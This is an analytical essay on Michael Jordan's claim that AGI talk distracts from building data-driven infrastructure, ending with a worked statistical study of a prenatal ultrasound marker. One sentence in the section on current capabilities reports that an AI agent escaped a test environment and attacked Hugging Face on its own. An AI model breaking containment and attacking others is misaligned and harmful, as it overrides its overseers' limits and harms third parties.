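# Michael I. Jordan's argument that AGI talk distracts from engineering intelligent infrastructure

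## Who makes the argument, and the terms it uses

Michael I. Jordan is an American statistician and machine learning researcher. Since 2018 he has argued that the pursuit of human-like artificial intelligence (AI) distracts from the more urgent job of building an engineering discipline for the large systems that already draw conclusions from data and act on them in medicine, transport, commerce and finance. If he is right, the public should worry more about a hospital that relies on stale data, or a music service that pays its artists almost nothing, than about a machine that escapes human control, and more money and talent should go to fixing such problems.

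Many prominent researchers rank the risks the other way. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lay the foundations of modern neural networks, has warned for several years that superintelligent systems could threaten human existence, though Goldman (2026) reported that his outlook on safety had recently shifted "by a big margin". Democracy Now! reported that over 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI firms want the US government to back an international effort to pace the development of the most advanced systems.

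Jordan does not argue that superintelligence is impossible. When his interviewer in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) suggested that he found the concept absurd, he instead called it a science-fiction term, harmless in small doses and very harmful as the dominant discourse. He had gone further in May 2026, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026). Of the idea that many artificial brains might fuse into something far more powerful, he said: "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it." The distraction claim is that talk of human-level AI, superintelligence or extinction takes attention and resources from more useful work or from present harms. Jordan's version can be true even if such machines are possible, but only if the danger is small or remote, or if thinking about it now does little to reduce it.

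### Jordan's path

Jordan, who is 70, came to computing from psychology. According to the WLA Prize (2022), which he received that year, he took a first degree in psychology in 1978, a master's in mathematics (statistics) in 1980 and a doctorate in cognitive science, the study of how minds process information, in 1985. He taught for ten years in the brain and cognitive sciences department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then moved in 1998 to the University of California, Berkeley, with posts in statistics and computer science. He is now emeritus there and works in Paris at Inria, the French national institute for digital research, where, according to the BBVA Foundation, he heads a chair in markets and machine learning.

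Jordan made his name by developing machine-learning methods, two of which Schrepel's *Michael I. Jordan on AI’s Knowledge Problem* describes. In a mixture of experts, several small learning programs split a task, and another program decides how far to rely on each. Jordan published the idea in 1991 with three co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, who is now one of the best-known people warning that AI could end humanity. Latent Dirichlet allocation, from 2003, finds themes that run through a large collection of documents when no single document states them. In 2016 the academic search engine Semantic Scholar ranked Jordan the most influential computer scientist in the world. The result reached a wider public through the journal Science and through EdTech Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Spotlights Academia’s Dominant Player* (2016). The ranking concerns his influence on other people's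 research, so it lends no particular weight to his forecasts.

"I've never actually thought of myself as an AI researcher," Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk. The AI field's main American society nonetheless made him a fellow in 2002, and its main international conference gave him its research prize in 2016. In a prize speech in June 2025, he described his field as "machine learning, also referred to nowadays as AI". His remark about not being an AI researcher is best read as a statement about goals, since he worked on many of the same techniques as AI researchers but did not share their wish to build a thinking machine.

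In *Acceptance speech*, Jordan (2025) said he moved to Europe partly "to flee the current Silicon Valley zeitgeist". He had always seen information technology as a way to extend human intelligence and creativity, and he felt that Silicon Valley had once agreed. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) gave the music company United Masters as a good example of a data-driven market, one of the alternatives he recommends. He disclosed in a footnote that he sits on the company's board and advised on the market's design.

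### Four aims for computing

Machine learning has a computer find patterns in data, whereas older software followed rules a programmer wrote. In the most common form, the program contains a large set of adjustable numbers. It makes a prediction, compares it with the known answer, and changes each number slightly to reduce the error. Practitioners call this gradient descent. A spam filter can learn this way from messages that people have marked as junk.

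Jordan's 2018 essay separated three aims people might have for such methods. One of them, which he calls human-imitative AI, dates from the 1950s and is to build a machine that thinks as a person does. A chatbot is the nearest everyday example. He has called this aim grand and worthy, but he objects to treating it as the main goal of information technology.

Intelligence augmentation uses computation and data to extend what people can do. A search engine extends a person's memory, and a translation service lets someone read a letter in a language they never learned.

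Intelligent infrastructure is a web of computation, data and physical things that supports decisions across a whole domain such as medicine or transport. Road navigation is a small example. Phones report traffic speeds, an app predicts delays, and drivers pick their routes, which changes the traffic that the phones report next. The builder of infrastructure has to work out what happens when a million people act on the advice at once, whereas a search engine can serve each person well without regard to the others.

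Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the fourth aim, is a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though people use the term loosely. Jordan's 2025 paper describes AGI as machines that would surpass human cognitive abilities, "whatever that might mean", and in May 2026 he called it a PR term that confuses young people. Experts disagree about whether any present system qualifies, so there is no agreed everyday example.

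Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, means a system that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster falls well short because it can only play chess. Some company leaders speak as if superintelligence were close or already arriving. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". The singularity is the supposed threshold at which AI surpasses human beings.

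An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The familiar example is a large enough asteroid. A pandemic that killed millions would be a catastrophe, but it would not meet the definition if civilization recovered.

### Working vocabulary

A general-purpose model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word. The same model can draft a complaint to a landlord, translate it and write a small program to file the replies.

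The word "agent" has two meanings, and Jordan's argument relies on both. In AI, an agent is a system that takes many steps, using tools such as a web browser, to complete a task like booking a trip. In economics, an agent is any party that acts in its own interest, such as a shopper or a drug company. When Jordan speaks of data flowing among billions of agents, he mostly means people and firms.

A false positive is a signal that something is there when it isn't, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm. (The opposite mistake, silence during a real fire, is a false negative.)

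A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, built by a method that captures the true value at a stated rate, often 95%. Jordan usually calls these ranges error bars. For example, a pollster might report 52% support, give or take three points. If the pollster drew many new samples and built a range from each in the same way, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true level of support. This holds only if the sampling is sound, because a huge poll of people who don't represent the population gives a very narrow range around a wrong number.

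Provenance means where data came from, when and how someone collected it, and whether conclusions drawn from it still apply. On Machine Learning Street Talk, Jordan gave the example of a patient deciding whether to have an operation. The doctor quotes survival rates for similar patients, then mentions that the figures are ten years old. The patient should now be less sure, and Jordan wants the uncertainty interval to widen accordingly. He complains that nobody currently builds systems that record the age of data with the data and factor it into the stated uncertainty.

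Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested parties produce a desired overall result. In the classic example, one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, which gives the cutter a reason to cut evenly. Jordan explains the field by comparison with physics. A physicist can use Newton's laws to predict the path of a ball, while a bridge builder starts with the goal of a bridge that stands and works back to a design. Similarly, game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, predicts what players will do under given rules, while mechanism design starts from the desired outcome and works back to the rules.

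### How the label "AI" went away and came back

Jordan bases his objection to the term "AI" on its history. John McCarthy, a young mathematician, coined it in the 1950s for the project of building human-level intelligence in a machine, which he expected to achieve largely through logic. In Jordan's telling, McCarthy wanted to distinguish his program from that of Norbert Wiener, an older professor at MIT. Wiener called his own vision cybernetics, and it drew on statistics, control theory (the study of how to steer a system using feedback, as a thermostat does) and operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. Jordan says Wiener's methods won out, but people came to call them by McCarthy's term.

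The AI researcher Arthur Samuel introduced the phrase "machine learning" in 1959. Jordan recounts that over the following decades, people in statistics, control theory and operations research took it up and brought their own experience to it. Several widely used methods came from those fields. Industry then adopted machine learning where the public didn't see it. When Jordan visited Amazon around 2000, the company was using it to predict, for example, whether a ship would run late in the Indian Ocean and delay parts further down the supply chain. Jordan thinks the real progress happened in this tradition, where few people called their work AI.

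Developers then applied the same gradient-based methods to human language, and the resulting language models produced fluent prose. Because these models answer in full sentences, they seem like people in a way that software for predicting shipping delays does not. Jordan thinks this appearance revived the old label and the old goal.

Parts of this history are open to question. In May 2026 Jordan dated the label's return to "maybe five or so years ago", yet he was already objecting to it in April 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The revival must have begun earlier, with the neural networks that learned to recognize images and play the board game Go, and language models made it much bigger. Jordan also says little about the researchers who took their inspiration from the mind. David Rumelhart, a psychologist and Jordan's doctoral adviser, was lead author on a 1986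 paper that helped make it practical to train neural networks with many layers. Jordan concedes that metaphors from neuroscience are part of his heritage, but says they came to feel inadequate once he saw real systems at work. Still, the study of human cognition led to today's language models more directly than a contest between Wiener and McCarthy would suggest.

### The texts, and what AI can do now

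Jordan first made the argument in "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", which he posted on Medium on April 19, 2018 (New Savanna, 2018). A month later, Wright (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, brought it to the attention of computing researchers and highlighted his warning that the public conversation could blind people to the full range of what was at stake. Harvard Data Science Review published its version on July 1, 2019, with eleven commentaries, according to the journal's listing *Michael I. Jordan*. Jordan's rejoinder, "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics", appeared the same day.

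The economics in that title became central to his case. In February 2025 he opened a Paris conference by attacking the plan to spend "billions and trillions of dollars" on a "super AGI", as HEC Paris reported. Later that year he published the paper on a collectivist perspective, in which he treats intelligence as partly a product of societies and markets and asks engineers to design for both. His latest views appear in three interviews. In the first, which Machine Learning Street Talk released on May 21, 2026, he dwelt on the harm he thinks talk of superintelligence does to people in their twenties. Arthur Cerf's interview with him for the French newspaper Libération followed on October 4, after a summer of incidents with AI agents. In the third, which Thibault Schrepel released on November 30, Jordan returned to missing error bars and to regulation.

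The targets of his criticism changed over those eight years. "AI wasn't enough, so they started talking about AGI," he told Cerf, and after AGI came superintelligence. The technology changed too. As of December 2026, general-purpose models write fluent text and working software, and as agents they carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI said that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, according to Fortune (2026), though the figure doesn't measure the value of the agents' work. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own. AI systems have also settled famous open problems in mathematics and beaten physicians on simulated cases.

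In 2019, Jordan wrote that science was very far from understanding thought, and that he found it inexplicable that people selling AI believed McCarthy's goal was within reach. The first claim may well still be true, but the second looks much weaker now, and Jordan has partly conceded the point. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that gradient descent at massive scale works "more than we would've ever imagined", and that if passing for human in conversation counts as the old AI problem, the problem is solved.

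## The argument step by step, and its first critics

Jordan made his 2018 case in an essay and never numbered its steps. They come to six premises and a conclusion:

1. The label "AI" covers several different aims, such as imitating people, augmenting them and building infrastructure.
2. Most useful progress came from fields that did not try to imitate people.
3. Success at imitating people is not sufficient for good infrastructure.
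4. Success at imitating people is not necessary for good infrastructure either.
5. Infrastructure has technical problems of its own, which researchers working on imitation do not treat as central.
6. Attention, money and talent are limited, and excitement about human-like machines draws them away from those problems.
7. Therefore research and policy should put infrastructure first.

The conclusion needs one more premise, that work on infrastructure would do more good than anything else the same people could do. Someone could accept the other six premises and still prioritize the risks of superintelligence, because even a small chance of extinction might outweigh many bad diagnoses. Jordan believes the missing premise and supports it mostly with examples of harm that he thinks has already happened, such as doctors using outdated data to interpret a prenatal scan.

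Jordan puts infrastructure first, but he also regards human-imitative AI as a worthy science. He wrote in his 2019 rejoinder that this work and the study of the brain might one day explain in mathematical terms what thought is. He also singled out a commentary by the computer scientist Maria Fasli on the open problems of human-imitative AI, partly to show that he didn't oppose work on them.

### Which premises can go out of date

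Jordan's claim that the label "AI" covers several aims is conceptual, so no new model can refute it. If anything, the newer terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" have added to the confusion. His claim that success in imitating human intelligence would not be sufficient to solve infrastructure problems is also largely conceptual, because it concerns what kind of problems these are.

Jordan's claim about the sources of progress is empirical. In 2018 it fitted fraud detection, product recommendation and logistics well. Since then the most visible progress has come from language models. Whether they support his claim depends on how credit for neural networks is divided, since these borrow an idea from the brain but learn by methods from optimization. His judgments about how far AI had come in imitating humans have held up less well. *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big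 Data*, an IEEE Spectrum interview older than the essay, summarized him as holding that computer vision was no further along than physics was when Newton sat under his apple tree, which would be a strange description of today's vision systems.

The premise about attention assumes that researchers and money are limited, which is obviously true, and that AGI talk draws them away from infrastructure, which is a factual question. Jordan answers that question from his impression of the public debate rather than from figures on funding or careers. AGI talk could also partly help infrastructure. A student who enters the field because of AGI may end up in medical statistics, and a hospital can rent computing power built for chatbots. Jordan's conclusion is a claim about priorities, so it depends on values and on how likely one thinks the various dangers are.

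### Sufficient, necessary or just useful

Jordan argues that human-imitative AI would not be sufficient to build intelligent infrastructure, because infrastructure has problems of its own. Knowledge is spread across many places, changes quickly and is inconsistent. A patient's hospital, pharmacy and family doctor may hold three different lists of their medicines. Some people generate a lot of data and most generate little, so a system can do well on average and badly for a patient with a rare condition. Useful data often belongs to competitors. Two banks may each see half of a fraud, but neither wants to show the other its customers' accounts. People also respond to incentives, so if an app gives the fastest route to users who say they are in a hurry, users who aren't will say it too.

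In his 2025 paper, Jordan also contrasts two databases. A bank can compute its clients' average balance from its records. A hospital that wants to know whether a treatment will help a new patient cannot look up the answer, because that patient isn't in the records. The hospital has to reason about the population the earlier patients came from, how they got into the database and how uncertain the prediction is. Jordan calls this inferential thinking, which a fast, well-organized database does not provide.

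A more intelligent machine would help with some of these problems, but it would not give a bank a reason to share its records with a rival. The best reply to Jordan is that AGI, by definition, would match both the clerks who operate infrastructure and the engineers, economists and lawyers who design it, so it could design the infrastructure itself. I think this reply defeats the strong version of his claim, that human-level machines would do nothing to solve infrastructure problems. But AGI would still need data that nobody has collected, and consent from the people who hold existing data.

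Jordan's claim that human-imitative AI isn't necessary for good infrastructure is easy to accept, since card payment networks and air traffic control work without a thinking machine. But something can be neither sufficient nor necessary and still be well worth having, as a seat belt is in a crash. The argument therefore depends on how much progress on imitating human intelligence raises the odds of good infrastructure, compared with putting the same effort into infrastructure directly. That can't be settled by logic, and in 2018 Jordan turned to the history of engineering.

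### Bridges, factories and the artificial chemist

Jordan asked whether civil engineers had started by trying to make an artificial bricklayer, and whether people who wanted chemical factories should first have created an artificial chemist and left it to build the factory. He had already drawn on civil engineering in the earlier interview, in which IEEE Spectrum reported his fear that careless use of big data would lead to failures of analysis comparable to a national epidemic of collapsing bridges.

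As a warning, the analogy holds up well. People built bridges long before civil engineering existed, some of the bridges fell, and the discipline grew partly out of finding out why. Systems that draw conclusions from data now affect millions of people, and their builders have no comparable body of tested principles. (A discipline doesn't guarantee safety, as explosions at chemical plants show.)

Jordan's rhetorical question about the artificial chemist is a weaker argument. A single counterexample can refute the claim that imitation is necessary, and chemical engineering provides one. But nobody could have built an artificial chemist in 1900, so history doesn't show that this approach would have worked less well. Similarly, the fact that great cities grew up without electric light did not show in 1880 that electric light wouldn't help them. People can now test Jordan's question, because general-purpose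 models do some of the work of researchers.

In 2025 Jordan used the analogy differently. He wrote that chemical and electrical engineers brought complex phenomena under control with modular designs, whose parts can be designed, tested and repaired separately. This was possible because they had Schrödinger's equation and Maxwell's equations to guide them. In AI, he wrote, "we are winging it" without any equivalent.

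The chemical half of this history is doubtful. MIT began teaching chemical engineering in 1888, and by 1915 the chemist Arthur D. Little was describing factories as combinations of standard steps such as drying and distilling. Chemical engineers had their modules before Erwin Schrödinger published his equation in 1926. This is encouraging for Jordan's project, because it suggests that a discipline can start without a founding equation. A more serious difference between the older disciplines and Jordan's is that people, unlike steel, change their behavior when they learn how an engineer plans to use them, which is why Jordan wants economics in the new discipline.

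### The commentaries of 2019

Most of the eleven commentaries in Harvard Data Science Review accepted Jordan's distinction between human-imitative AI and other aims. In his rejoinder he named two authors who did not, Brendan McCord and the financial economist Andrew Lo.

McCord asked what should guide researchers if not the brain, and found it "exceedingly difficult to imagine what other intelligence there could be." Jordan replied with a story about Martian computer scientists who look to Earth for something intelligent to copy. They notice brains, but a brain has around a hundred billion intricate neurons, and the Martians can't work out how the whole produces thought. Then they notice that in any city, nearly every restaurant has the ingredients for every dish it offers, day after day. This happens because many small parties make local decisions, each with only a little of the information.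 The system adapts to bad weather, works at small and large scale, and has run for thousands of years. The Martians, who have no special attachment to humans, readily call it intelligent.

The story answers McCord's question as he put it. He could still object that the food supply depends on human brains at every step, so the Martians would be copying those too. Jordan answers that many decisions in a market require very little of a person, so programs could imitate them while designers concentrated on how they fit together. This is plausible for reordering tomatoes but less so for noticing that a batch is poisoned. A food market is also good at only a narrow range of things, and the Martians would not learn from it how to prove a theorem.

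Jordan then gave a more practical example, an app that recommends routes to the airport and, once many people use it, sends them all into the same jam. He called it absurd for a company to try to fix this by learning who is in a hurry, because such preferences change from moment to moment and nobody should want a company to pry that closely. He proposed a market in which stretches of street bid for drivers, and drivers decide how much a faster trip is worth to them that day. In such a market, a lawyer on the way to lunch could outbid a cleaner who is late for work. Jordan wrote that drivers would pay "in some currency", which could mean something like an equal weekly allowance of tokens, though he didn't develop the idea.

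Jordan granted that markets need regulation and compared them to gravity, which makes bridges fall but can't be ignored by civil engineers. The comparison is generous to markets because they, unlike gravity, can be changed by lobbying.

Lo wanted researchers to model human failings so that designers could build tools that correct for them. Jordan called this another description of intelligence augmentation, or "stupidity mitigation". He agreed that people see patterns that aren't there and mistake correlation for cause, but he doubted that modeling these weaknesses was the best way to avoid them. Lo's argument is stronger where a person makes the final decision. If doctors regularly misread a test result, for example, the designer of the screen that displays it needs to know how they misread it.

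To illustrate the danger of false patterns, Jordan joked that the commentators on the West Coast agreed with him and those on the East Coast did not. If a trait divides people at random, like a coin flip, it has a 1 in 8,192 chance of exactly matching a given split of the thirteen commentators. A program that tried a million such traits would find about 120 perfect but meaningless matches. Jordan complained that most AI systems of the time handled error bars too poorly to guard against this.

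The statistician David Donoho contributed the phrase Jordan liked best, "recycled intelligence". According to Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019), Donoho meant that a machine makes new decisions by reusing people's records of what they did when faced with a task. The machine may score better than people because it doesn't get tired. But Donoho denied that it extends the range of what humans can do, and he warned that it may make systematic errors. His example was a spellchecker, which is as likely to introduce memorable errors into a careful speller's text as to improve it.

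Jordan thought Donoho's phrase was exactly right for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. But he said the Go program AlphaGo worked differently, by trying vast numbers of moves in simulation and keeping what succeeded. Developers of current general-purpose models use both methods, so Donoho's description is out of date for these models. An AI system that proves a theorem no person had managed to prove is not replaying a recorded human answer. His warning about systematic error still applies, because a model can learn the same mistake from thousands of people.

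Other commentators extended Jordan's case. Emmanuel Candès, John Duchi and Chiara Sabatti pointed out that a machine that imitates people inherits their limits, and Jordan replied that technology had been useful precisely because it took us beyond such limits, for example by detecting light our eyes cannot see. The roboticist Rodney Brooks shared Jordan's puzzlement that companies thought human-level AI was within reach, and discussed what existing methods lacked. Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"*, agreed that the field needed an engineering discipline whose systems work as claimed, but thought Jordan had left out a crucial part of the engineering challenge and a lesson from the old rivalry between AI and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines. Jordan declined to join either camp, saying that he cared more about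 linking computation to the outside world than about using it to explore an inner one.

### Intelligence as a social product

In 2018 Jordan mainly asked engineers to stop using the human mind as their model. By 2025 he was also arguing that they had misunderstood human intelligence. Humans are social animals, he wrote, and much of their intelligence comes from society and culture. For example, a person looking for fruit alone may not find any. Once there is a market for produce, the same person can count on fruit being available and open a pastry shop.

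He also uses an experiment with mice in a maze that has twice as much food down the left branch as down the right. To have the best chance of a meal, a mouse should always go left, but real mice go left only about two times in three, and people do much the same in similar situations. Suppose that food appears on the left in two trials out of three and on the right in the rest. A lone mouse that always goes left eats 67% of the time, while one that goes left two times in three eats only 56% of the time, so splitting its visits looks like a mistake.

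Now suppose that 300 mice face 200 portions on the left and 100 on the right. If they all go left, the 100 portions on the right go to waste. If they split two to one, each mouse gets a portion. Jordan finds it appealing to think that evolution favored splitting for this reason, and he credits the idea to a 2011 paper by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo. In 2019, he had brushed aside Lo's interest in human failings. Choosing the side with less food may look like a failing in a single mouse but make sense for the group, and an engineer who tested mice one at a time would "correct" it.

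Jordan applies the same view to language models. A model learns from text written by a vast number of people and can form useful abstractions where their contributions agree, even though it seems like a single human-like entity. He therefore considers it as valid to compare a model to a culture as to a person, since a culture also holds stories and opinions and can even have a personality. "You are interacting with a collective, not a singular intelligence", he said in Thriving on Overload's *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (2025).

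The comparison is helpful for deciding who deserves payment for a model's output, or for explaining why its opinions are inconsistent. It is less helpful for predicting what an agent will do. A person also learns language and most of their knowledge from others, and then acts as one person. An AI agent can likewise act as a single party, wherever its training data came from.

In the 2025 paper, Jordan calls for social welfare to be part of a system's design from the start. Designers should understand and respect participants' goals, and arrange incentives so that the overall result is good for them. This requires computing, statistics and economics together. Jordan notes that universities already teach these in pairs: machine learning combines computing with statistical inference, econometrics combines inference with economics, and algorithmic game theory combines economics with computing.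 He thinks academia has yet to take up the combination of all three. He doesn't say how a designer should weigh one person's welfare against another's, although many of the hardest disputes would be about that.

### A parallel critique of AGI

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, had already criticized AGI talk for its individualism, drawing on philosophy and the social study of science. They distinguish two forms of individualism. One is assuming that intelligence belongs to a single person or machine, and the other is testing each machine alone, on tasks that involve nobody else, as most AI benchmarks do. They suspect that such testing is one reason systems cause harms their developers failed to anticipate, since it leaves out the social setting in which people will use the systems.

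Their survey of definitions also supports Jordan's complaint about labels. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, while other definitions leave out physical tasks. The authors argue that such choices express values, because calling something intelligent partly means approving of what it does.

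One of their examples poses a problem for Jordan's argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of superintelligent machines, counts firms, academic communities and humankind as a whole as collective intelligences. He also compares machines with all of humanity's combined ability. So a person can accept that intelligence is social and still worry about superintelligence, which might take the form of a large society of cooperating AI agents.

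The authors also think we should learn from democracy, whereas Jordan looks first to markets. Following the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, they hold that some public problems need votes and discussion, because people have to agree on what the common good is before they can pursue it. They cite a study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but many groups admitted only one member per household, usually a man, or met when women had work to do at home. Excluding women made the groups less fair and less effective. A well-designed market might have allocated firewood efficiently, but it would not have given the women a say in the rules.

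In 2025 the three joined thirteen other researchers in arguing more broadly against AGI as the field's guiding aim. Their paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), describes six traps that they think AGI talk makes worse. Two are close to Jordan's concerns. In the "illusion of consensus", people who use the same word wrongly assume that they share a goal. "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, much as programmers who take shortcuts leave more work for later.

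But while Jordan wants infrastructure to come first, they want many specific goals, with more kinds of people helping to choose them. They point out that the field neglected deep learning for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. That history should make everyone, including Jordan, cautious about ranking research programs. If the field does need a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". Jordan would surely agree, but so would most people at OpenAI, and the phrase doesn't help a funder choose between a better hospital database and a larger language model.

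## A prenatal scan read against outdated data

Early in his 2018 essay, Jordan describes an ultrasound scan from about fourteen years before, when his wife was pregnant. A geneticist pointed out white spots around the heart of the fetus. She told the couple that these were markers for Down syndrome and that their risk had gone up to 1 in 20. They could find out for certain through amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle to test the fetus's chromosomes. The procedure carried about a 1 in 300 risk of losing the pregnancy.

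Jordan looked up the source of the numbers and found that a UK study had established the spots as a predictor about a decade earlier. He also noticed that the clinic's machine had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the study. A sharper machine can show specks that an older one would have blurred, so he told the geneticist that the spots were probably "white noise". By his account, she replied that this explained why Down syndrome diagnoses had risen a few years earlier, when the new machine arrived. She presumably meant suspected cases, since a chromosome test would not confirm a false positive. The couple declined the amniocentesis and had a healthy daughter. Jordan then estimated that many thousands of people around the world had received the same news that day, and concluded that some of them must have lost healthy babies because of a needless test.

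### How a sharper picture changes the risk

An example with illustrative numbers shows how this could happen. Among 10,000 pregnancies with a risk of 1 in 400 before the scan, 25 fetuses have Down syndrome and 9,975 do not. Suppose the older machine shows white spots in 20% of affected fetuses and 1% of the others, or 5 affected fetuses and about 100 unaffected ones. A woman whose scan shows spots then has a risk of 5 in 105, or 1 in 21, which is close to the geneticist's figure.

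Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in one step. The odds after the scan equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times as often the spots appear in affected fetuses as in unaffected ones, here 20% divided by 1%, or 20. Odds of 1 to 399 become 20 to 399, or about 1 to 20.

Now suppose a sharper machine shows spots in 5% of unaffected fetuses and still in 20% of affected ones. The ratio drops to 4 and the risk to about 1 in 101, but a clinic that relies on the old study will keep quoting 1 in 21.

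| Per 10,000 pregnancies | Older machine | Sharper machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected fetuses with spots | 5 | 5 |
| Unaffected fetuses with spots | 100 | 499 |
| Risk of Down syndrome when spots appear | 1 in 21 | 1 in 101 |
| Amniocenteses, if every woman with spots accepts | 105 | 504 |
| Expected losses at 1 in 300 | 0.35 | 1.7 |

The new machine leads to 399 extra procedures and 1.3 extra losses, and it finds no additional cases of Down syndrome. If only half the women accept the test, both figures halve. The loss rate is also dated. Later estimates for amniocentesis mostly fall between 1 in 300 and 1 in 1,000, and at the lower rate the extra procedures would cause 0.4 losses.

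Couples still have to decide whether to have amniocentesis once they know the corrected risk. If the test causes a loss in 1 in 300 pregnancies, it is about three times as likely to find Down syndrome as to end the pregnancy even when the chance of Down syndrome is 1 in 101, and about fourteen times as likely when the chance is 1 in 21. Some couples would accept the test at 1 in 21 but refuse it at 1 in 101, so they need the correct figure.

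The example assumes that the sharper machine adds only noise. It might also reveal spots in more of the affected fetuses, which would push the estimated risk back up. But with spots in 5% of unaffected fetuses, the old figure of 1 in 21 would be right only if every affected fetus had them too.

### What obstetric research found

The spots, called echogenic intracardiac foci, are small areas in the fetal heart that look about as bright as bone on a scan. They do not affect how the heart works. For the spots to raise a risk from 1 in 400 to 1 in 20, their likelihood ratio would have to be 21.

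Pooled estimates fall far short of that. Agathokleous, Chaveeva and colleagues (2013) combined 14 studies of the foci in *Meta-analysis of second-trimester markers for trisomy 21*. They found foci in 24.4% of fetuses with trisomy 21, the extra chromosome that causes Down syndrome, and in 3.9% of those without it. The likelihood ratio was 5.83 (95% confidence interval 5.02 to 6.77), which would raise a risk of 1 in 400 to about 1 in 69. In 2001, Smith-Bindman and colleagues had found a ratio of only 2.8 after excluding fetuses with major defects. Their *Second-Trimester Ultrasound to Detect Fetuses With Down Syndrome* pooled 56 articles from 1980 to 1999, so it covered the older machines.

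The ratio is lower still when the rest of the scan is normal, because the absence of other markers lowers the risk. Agathokleous and colleagues multiplied 5.83 by the ratios for the absence of seven other markers and got 0.95, which leaves the risk almost unchanged. This calculation assumes the markers are independent, which nobody had systematically checked. It also applies only if the sonographer looked for all seven. Without the two most recent, a small or missing nasal bone and an unusually placed artery, the result is about 2.9.

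So 1 in 20 was probably too high for a woman whose risk before the scan was 1 in 400, whichever machine the clinic used. But Jordan doesn't say what the risk was before the scan. If it was about 1 in 110, which is typical at around age 40, a ratio of 5.83 would raise it to 1 in 20. The geneticist's figure might then have been a fair reading of the research on foci in general, though still too high if the rest of the scan was normal.

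Jordan doesn't name the UK study either. One candidate is *Echogenic foci in the fetal heart* (Sepulveda, Cullen and colleagues, 1995), which called the foci a marker of chromosomal abnormality. Another is a 1996 study in which Simpson and colleagues followed 228 fetuses with foci and no other finding, all with mothers under 35. They found one case of Down syndrome, a rate far below the 1 in 20 in Jordan's account, and one other chromosomal abnormality. They still suggested that doctors consider a chromosome test in every such case.

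Prefumo, Presti and colleagues (2001), in *Isolated echogenic foci in the fetal heart*, come closest to supporting Jordan's explanation. They wrote that doctors seemed to be detecting the foci more often, and named modern equipment as a likely reason, along with earlier scans and more views of the heart. At a London hospital, they also compared 239 fetuses that had foci but no other finding with 7,449 whose scans were clear. The first group had no cases of Down syndrome and the second had three. A true risk of 1 in 20 would have produced about twelve cases among the 239, so the study rules out that figure for these patients. It can't rule out 1 in 101, because a risk that low would have given about a 9% chance of seeing no cases. Doctors had already found most of the hospital's affected pregnancies through an earlier scan, so the remaining women were at lower risk than an unscreened group.

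Some reported foci are mistakes. *Echogenic intracardiac foci detection and location in the second-trimester ultrasound* (Jones, Battaglia and colleagues, 2024) describes a Welsh study in which a quality panel reviewed 858 scans with reported foci and agreed with the report in only 615.

The 14 pooled studies give less support to the idea that sharper machines add only noise. Their rates of foci in unaffected fetuses ranged from 1.6% to 5.7%, more than a threefold difference between clinics. If the extra foci were all noise, the clinics that saw more of them should have had clearly lower likelihood ratios, and they didn't. One study with a rate of 5.6% had a ratio of 6.6, while the study with the lowest rate had a ratio of 2.6. This is weak evidence because some of the studies included very few affected fetuses, but it suggests that looking more closely reveals more foci in both affected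 and unaffected fetuses.

Jordan's conversation with the geneticist, the pixel counts and the effect of the new machine all rest on his recollection, but obstetricians had described the general problem well before his wife's scan. Whittle (1997) warned in *Ultrasonographic “soft markers” of fetal chromosomal defects* that finding such markers might do more harm than good, partly because much of the data came from referral units, whose patients were not typical. HospiMedica's *Ultrasound Poor Detector of Down Syndrome* (2001), a report on the 2001 meta-analysis, stated that ultrasound screening might lead to the loss of more fetuses than the number of Down syndrome cases it detected. The geneticist was still quoting 1 in 20 about three years later. This fits Jordan's view that the fault lay in the medical system and not in one person's care, but it also means the system failed to pass on a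 correction researchers had already made.

His estimate of the scale is plausible as an upper limit. Jones and colleagues found foci in 4.6% of pregnancies. With roughly 370,000 births a day worldwide, that would be about 17,000 fetuses a day if every woman had a scan. But many women did not have one, and few of those who did can have been told of a risk as high as 1 in 20. The deaths are better documented. *Non-Invasive Screening Tools for Down's Syndrome* (2013) cites a 2008 estimate that about 400 babies without Down syndrome had been miscarried in England and Wales after procedures that followed false positive screening results. That figure covers every kind of screening, so the foci would account for only part of it.

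### A better test and a slow change of habit

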